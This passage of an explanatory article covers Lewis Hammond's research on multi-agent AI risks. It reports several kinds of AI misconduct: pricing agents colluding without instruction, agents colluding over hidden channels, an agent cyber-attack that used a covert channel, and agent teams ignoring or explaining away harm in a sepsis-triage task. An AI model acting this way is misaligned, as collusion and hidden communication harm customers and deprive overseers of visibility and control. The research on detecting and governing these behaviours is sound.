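- **Agent infrastructure.** Agents need ways to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments. Copying is one difficulty, since a banned agent could return as a fresh copy with no history. The partners want researchers to test and strengthen existing systems, because widely used ones are hard to replace.
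- **Oversight and control.** Projects might detect secret collusion, trace a failure back to the agents that caused it, or limit how fast agents can act so that a disturbance does not spread.

The partners put most emphasis on testbeds, since work in the other areas is hard to compare without them. They ruled out several kinds of project, including any solution that relies on a single organisation controlling all the agents. They also ruled out AI that helps people negotiate with one another, even though the foundation had funded the Harvard project on humanitarian crises.

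Simple games were also out of scope, unless applicants had a credible method for extending the results to agents that use natural language, tools and lasting memory. A study of the job-market game from Hammond's doctoral work would therefore not have qualified by itself. The rule directs money towards systems that people may soon use, but it could also exclude theory whose applications are not yet clear. Small games let researchers prove exactly why an outcome occurs, which is much harder in a simulation of language models.

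Applications closed on 8 August according to the call, but Hammond's announcement gave 9 August. The partners expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026. The foundation's home page showed no awards in mid-November, and no announcement had appeared by early December.

### A chief executive and Hammond's present post

On 8 September 2026, Fernández Ashman announced that the foundation had appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive, to start in October. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, where she worked on strategy for two years while the staff grew from dozens to hundreds. She had also helped launch a cybersecurity programme in New York City worth more than $100 million. The foundation already had a managing director, David Norman.

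In the same announcement, Hadfield said Goebelbecker would work with the existing team and named Hammond as research director. Two days later, Hammond spoke at a foundation seminar on governing AI agents with his colleague Marta Bieńkiewicz and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. By early December, there was no public confirmation that Goebelbecker had started and no sign that Hammond's post had changed. The foundation plans to revise its research priorities in 2027, which would be part of the research and strategy work Hammond co-leads.

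## His case for studying risks from interacting AI systems

Hammond wrote in his Future of Life Institute profile that he cares most about benefiting humanity, including future generations, and life more generally, as much as possible. He thinks AI systems that are broadly more capable than people may pose an *existential risk*, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, so he works on developing and governing such systems safely.

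In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a short talk at a workshop for AI safety researchers, Hammond (2023) argued for studying groups of AI systems. He said that advanced multi-agent systems were coming soon, including in high-stakes situations, and would bring different kinds of risk from single systems. He thought too little work addressed these risks, although there were many ways to make progress. The workshop was supposed to be about solutions, but he said he had brought a big list of risks.

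The argument depends most on its second step, because there would be little reason to study groups of agents separately if agents that are safe alone were always safe together.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) addressed this step mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a *delegation game*, several principals each hand every decision to an agent, and the agents then play a game with one another. The model has one set of payoffs for what the agents pursue and another for what their principals want. Hammond conceived the project's initial direction, and Oliver Sourbut, also at Oxford, proved most of the main results.

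Delegation can go wrong through a failure of *control*, when an agent does not act as its principal would like, or a failure of *cooperation*, when agents do not work well together. Either failure can be a problem of *alignment*, which concerns the agents' objectives, or of *capability*, which concerns how well they can achieve them. For example, a self-driving car might take the motorway when its passenger prefers the coast road. This is an alignment problem if the car's only objective is speed, and a capability problem if it miscalculated the route.

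The paper has a measure for each of the four combinations, and 1 is always the best score:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 − half the distance between the agent's payoff function and its principal's |
| Individual capability | (agent's payoff − worst available) / (best available − worst available), given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | 1 − the average distance between each agent's payoff function and the group's |
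| Collective capability | (group's payoff − worst equilibrium) / (best possible − worst equilibrium) |

Rescaling the payoff functions before measuring distances removes the effect of their units, so that only preferences count. The average for collective alignment gives more weight to agents with more at stake. The last formula applies to agents that make no individual mistakes, and the paper has a more general version.

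In an invented example, two farms share a well, and an agent controls each farm's pump. The table shows what each farm earns, with farm A first:

| | B pumps lightly | B pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A pumps lightly** | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **A pumps heavily** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent's preferences match its farmer's exactly and it makes no mistakes, so individual alignment and individual capability are both 1. An agent earns one unit more by pumping heavily, whatever the other does, so both pump heavily and each farm earns 1 when it could have earned 99. Collective capability is 0, and collective alignment is about 0.29 on the version of the formula used in the paper's experiments. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood proved that in games of this size the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible payoffs, even with perfect control.

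Giving the agents similar preferences does not always help. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a sum from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower sum, but the agent that named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Their interests are almost identical, yet each gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. The game illustrates another of the paper's results, that collective alignment can approach 1 while the principals still lose nearly everything.

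Perfect scores on control and collective capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse, not that the principals' total payoff is as high as possible. For example, if one agent treats its principal's mild preference as equal in importance to another principal's urgent need, the group can reach an efficient compromise that gives the mild preference too much weight.

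The team also generated random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed behaviour. This is a problem for testing real agents, because a record of what they did may not show what else they could have achieved. The model leaves out principals who step in themselves, as the two farmers might after seeing the water level fall.

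### Three ways for groups to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, turned the subject of the 2023 talk into a long report with 44 authors. They sorted failures by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** the agents have the same goal but choose actions that do not fit together.
- **Conflict:** their goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. The farms' shared well is an example.
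- **Collusion:** they cooperate where they should compete, for instance by keeping prices high.

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing selfish goals or at cooperating against someone else's interests.

Seven *risk factors* can lead to these failures. The table lists each one with an example from the report and the people who led or co-led work on it.

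| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide or cannot prove what they know | A seller can't convince a buyer that a used car is sound | Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
| Network effects | Small errors or changes spread | After eight AI rewrites of news articles, correct answers to factual questions fell from 96% to under 60% | Tomáš Gavenčiak (Charles University) |
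| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards harmful traits | Ranking agents against one another may favour aggression | The Anh Han (Teesside) |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a runaway loop | Trading algorithms worsened the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares | Wolfram Barfuss (Bonn) |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make dangerous threats | A Soviet system was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation | Caspar Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon) and Vojtěch Kovařík (Czech Technical University) |
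| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Several narrow chemistry tools together design a dangerous compound | Jan Kulveit (Charles University) |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new attacks and new weak points | Two models together wrote insecure code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for either alone | Christian Schroeder de Witt (Oxford) |

The evidence for these risks is uneven. The flash crash was a real event, but the authors call their discussion of emergent agency speculative, and emergent agency is the only risk factor without a case study.

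Hammond led and edited the report and also led its part on collusion. Jakob Foerster led the part on miscoordination, and Jesse Clifton worked with Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind on the part about conflict. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI led the discussion of governance, Akbir Khan of Anthropic led the one on AI safety, and Nisarg Shah of the University of Toronto led the one on ethics. The thirteen advisers included Vincent Conitzer and Gillian Hadfield. Not every author endorsed every claim in the report.

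### An experiment with an ambulance

The report includes a few new experiments. In one, two AI drivers had to make way for an ambulance approaching from behind on a two-lane road. Both drivers were versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. The researchers trained one on American rules, which they summarised as moving right for emergency vehicles, and the other on Indian rules, summarised as moving left. Another model described each simulated scene to the drivers, which then chose an action such as changing lane or keeping their speed. A run counted as a failure if their choices blocked the ambulance.

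The specially trained drivers failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while two copies of the ordinary model failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

The researchers had taught the drivers incompatible rules and given them no way to agree on a side, so the design almost guaranteed a high failure rate. The researchers acknowledged that the experiment was simple and might not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering. The experiment is still a clear example of a fault that separate tests would miss, because each driver could pass a test on its own country's rules.

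### Identifying and monitoring agents

Part of Hammond's governance work aims to give people the information they need to notice and trace such failures. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), he, Chan and others considered identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents have done. In *IDs for AI Systems*, from the same year, they proposed giving each running instance of a system an ID, so that someone dealing with an agent could look up information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions.

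The 2025 report connects these ideas to cooperation. An agent with a lasting identity can build a reputation, which gives others a reason to trust it. But monitoring can expose the private business of the people agents work for, so Hammond and colleagues called for methods that protect privacy. They expected companies to build communication protocols without much prompting, because these make agents more useful and therefore more profitable. Tools for reporting incidents bring in less money and may need government support.

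In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution brought together 40 experts for a workshop in Paris, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The foundation's *New Memo* summarises the resulting proposals under five headings: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. Hammond's September seminar was about these proposals, which the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) describes as a blueprint for governing multi-agent AI.

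An example in the 2025 report shows how the five might work. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so its user can choose later. If thousands of people had such assistants, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

- **Identify:** agent IDs and registries would let a restaurant trace the bookings to whoever is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** developers would test many assistants together in a simulated town before releasing them.
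- **Monitor:** booking sites would watch for sudden surges and stop them automatically, since people would react too slowly.
- **Report:** restaurants and developers would share early incidents before the problem became widespread.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance or purchasing standards would make careless behaviour expensive.

These measures also require cooperation, because a booking site that blocks anonymous agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. Each site therefore has a reason to wait for the others. For this reason, the seminar also considered who should carry out each action and how governments, companies and researchers could share the work.

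### Skills that can also do harm

One objection is that research on cooperation could make AI more dangerous. An agent that understands what others believe can deceive them as well as coordinate with them. The ability to make credible commitments can also be misused. A ransomware attacker, for example, will be more successful if an AI system can guarantee that payment will restore the victim's files.

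The foundation's answer is *differential progress*, which means favouring work that advances the beneficial uses of a skill more than the harmful ones. Hammond and colleagues gave reputation systems as an example. An agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards. A reputation for honesty is usually easier to sustain. They accepted that researchers cannot separate good and bad uses completely.

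This is a sensible way to choose between projects, but it relies on predicting how people will use a result. Collusion makes that especially hard. In the delegation model, higher collective capability benefits the principals, as it clearly would the two farms. But if the principals were rival shops, the same capability could help their agents keep prices high, and this would count as a success in the model because the customers are not players.

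### Aligning single systems first

Another objection is that researchers should first learn to align one system, because teaching an agent to bargain with others may achieve little if it doesn't reliably serve its own principal. Hammond and colleagues noted that this simpler problem of aligning a single system is far from solved. The mathematics of delegation games shows that alignment is not enough to ensure good collective outcomes, but it doesn't show how often groups of aligned agents will fail in practice.

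In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this with five Anthropic models. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

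No program could meet both the safety and savings goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. There was no general trend across tasks, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

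The main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the program, often did not check the whole, and sometimes ignored or explained away harm they had noticed. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent with the authority to fix problems anywhere in the program.

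This is strong evidence that agents that behave well alone may not do so in a group. It also casts some doubt on the expectation in the 2025 report that failures among agents with a shared goal will fade as models improve. But the remedy was fairly simple because one operator controlled the whole team. Nobody could appoint a safety lead for agents belonging to competing companies, the harder case in Hammond's work.

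### How fragile is collusion?

Collusion may also be less of a threat than it seems, because it needs patience. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month by keeping prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 that month, but then both compete and earn 6 a month from then on. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much a seller values next month's income compared with this month's. Keeping prices high is worthwhile if

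10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. If one seller's δ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4, the impatient one will undercut and the arrangement will collapse.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with language models that set prices in a simulated market without being told to collude. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended up.

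| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |

Collusion looks fragile in markets with many sellers or very different ones, but customers would still notice a price rise of 7% or 10%. A difference in model size did little to prevent collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Hammond and colleagues also expected many agents to run on a few similar models, which would reduce the variety that protects buyers. They cited a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% where two stations competed.

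Agents can also collude against the people they work for. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel while they worked on a task with others. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude without being told to. Agents given a hidden goal often planned to collude but did not act on the plan. What agents write could therefore give an early warning that their actions don't, but relying on it alone could overstate the danger.

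### Evidence and attention in 2026

When the 2025 report came out, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* acknowledged that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged. Real cases had emerged eighteen months later, in August 2026, when the foundation published *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. It discusses a cyber-attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents communicated through a hidden channel, and one justified continuing by referring to what its peers were doing. The UK AI Security Institute also found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated with other agents across separate tests.

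These incidents support Hammond's prediction that such systems were coming soon, and they are more persuasive than the ambulance experiment because nobody designed them to make a point. But they are cases of unwanted cooperation, so they provide little evidence about agents that faithfully serve rival principals and leave them all worse off.

His claim that these risks are neglected is weaker than it was in 2023. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, prepared for the Australian government, on agents that work across organisational boundaries. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) builds on the 2025 report's account of collusion and adapts safeguards from human institutions. The foundation also cites the report as an inspiration in its $10 million funding call.

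Companies are likely to be more interested in some risks from interacting AI systems than in others. A company whose own team of agents misses sepsis cases has good reason to fix the problem. When harm comes from interactions between several companies' agents, each company bears only part of it and may leave the problem to the others.
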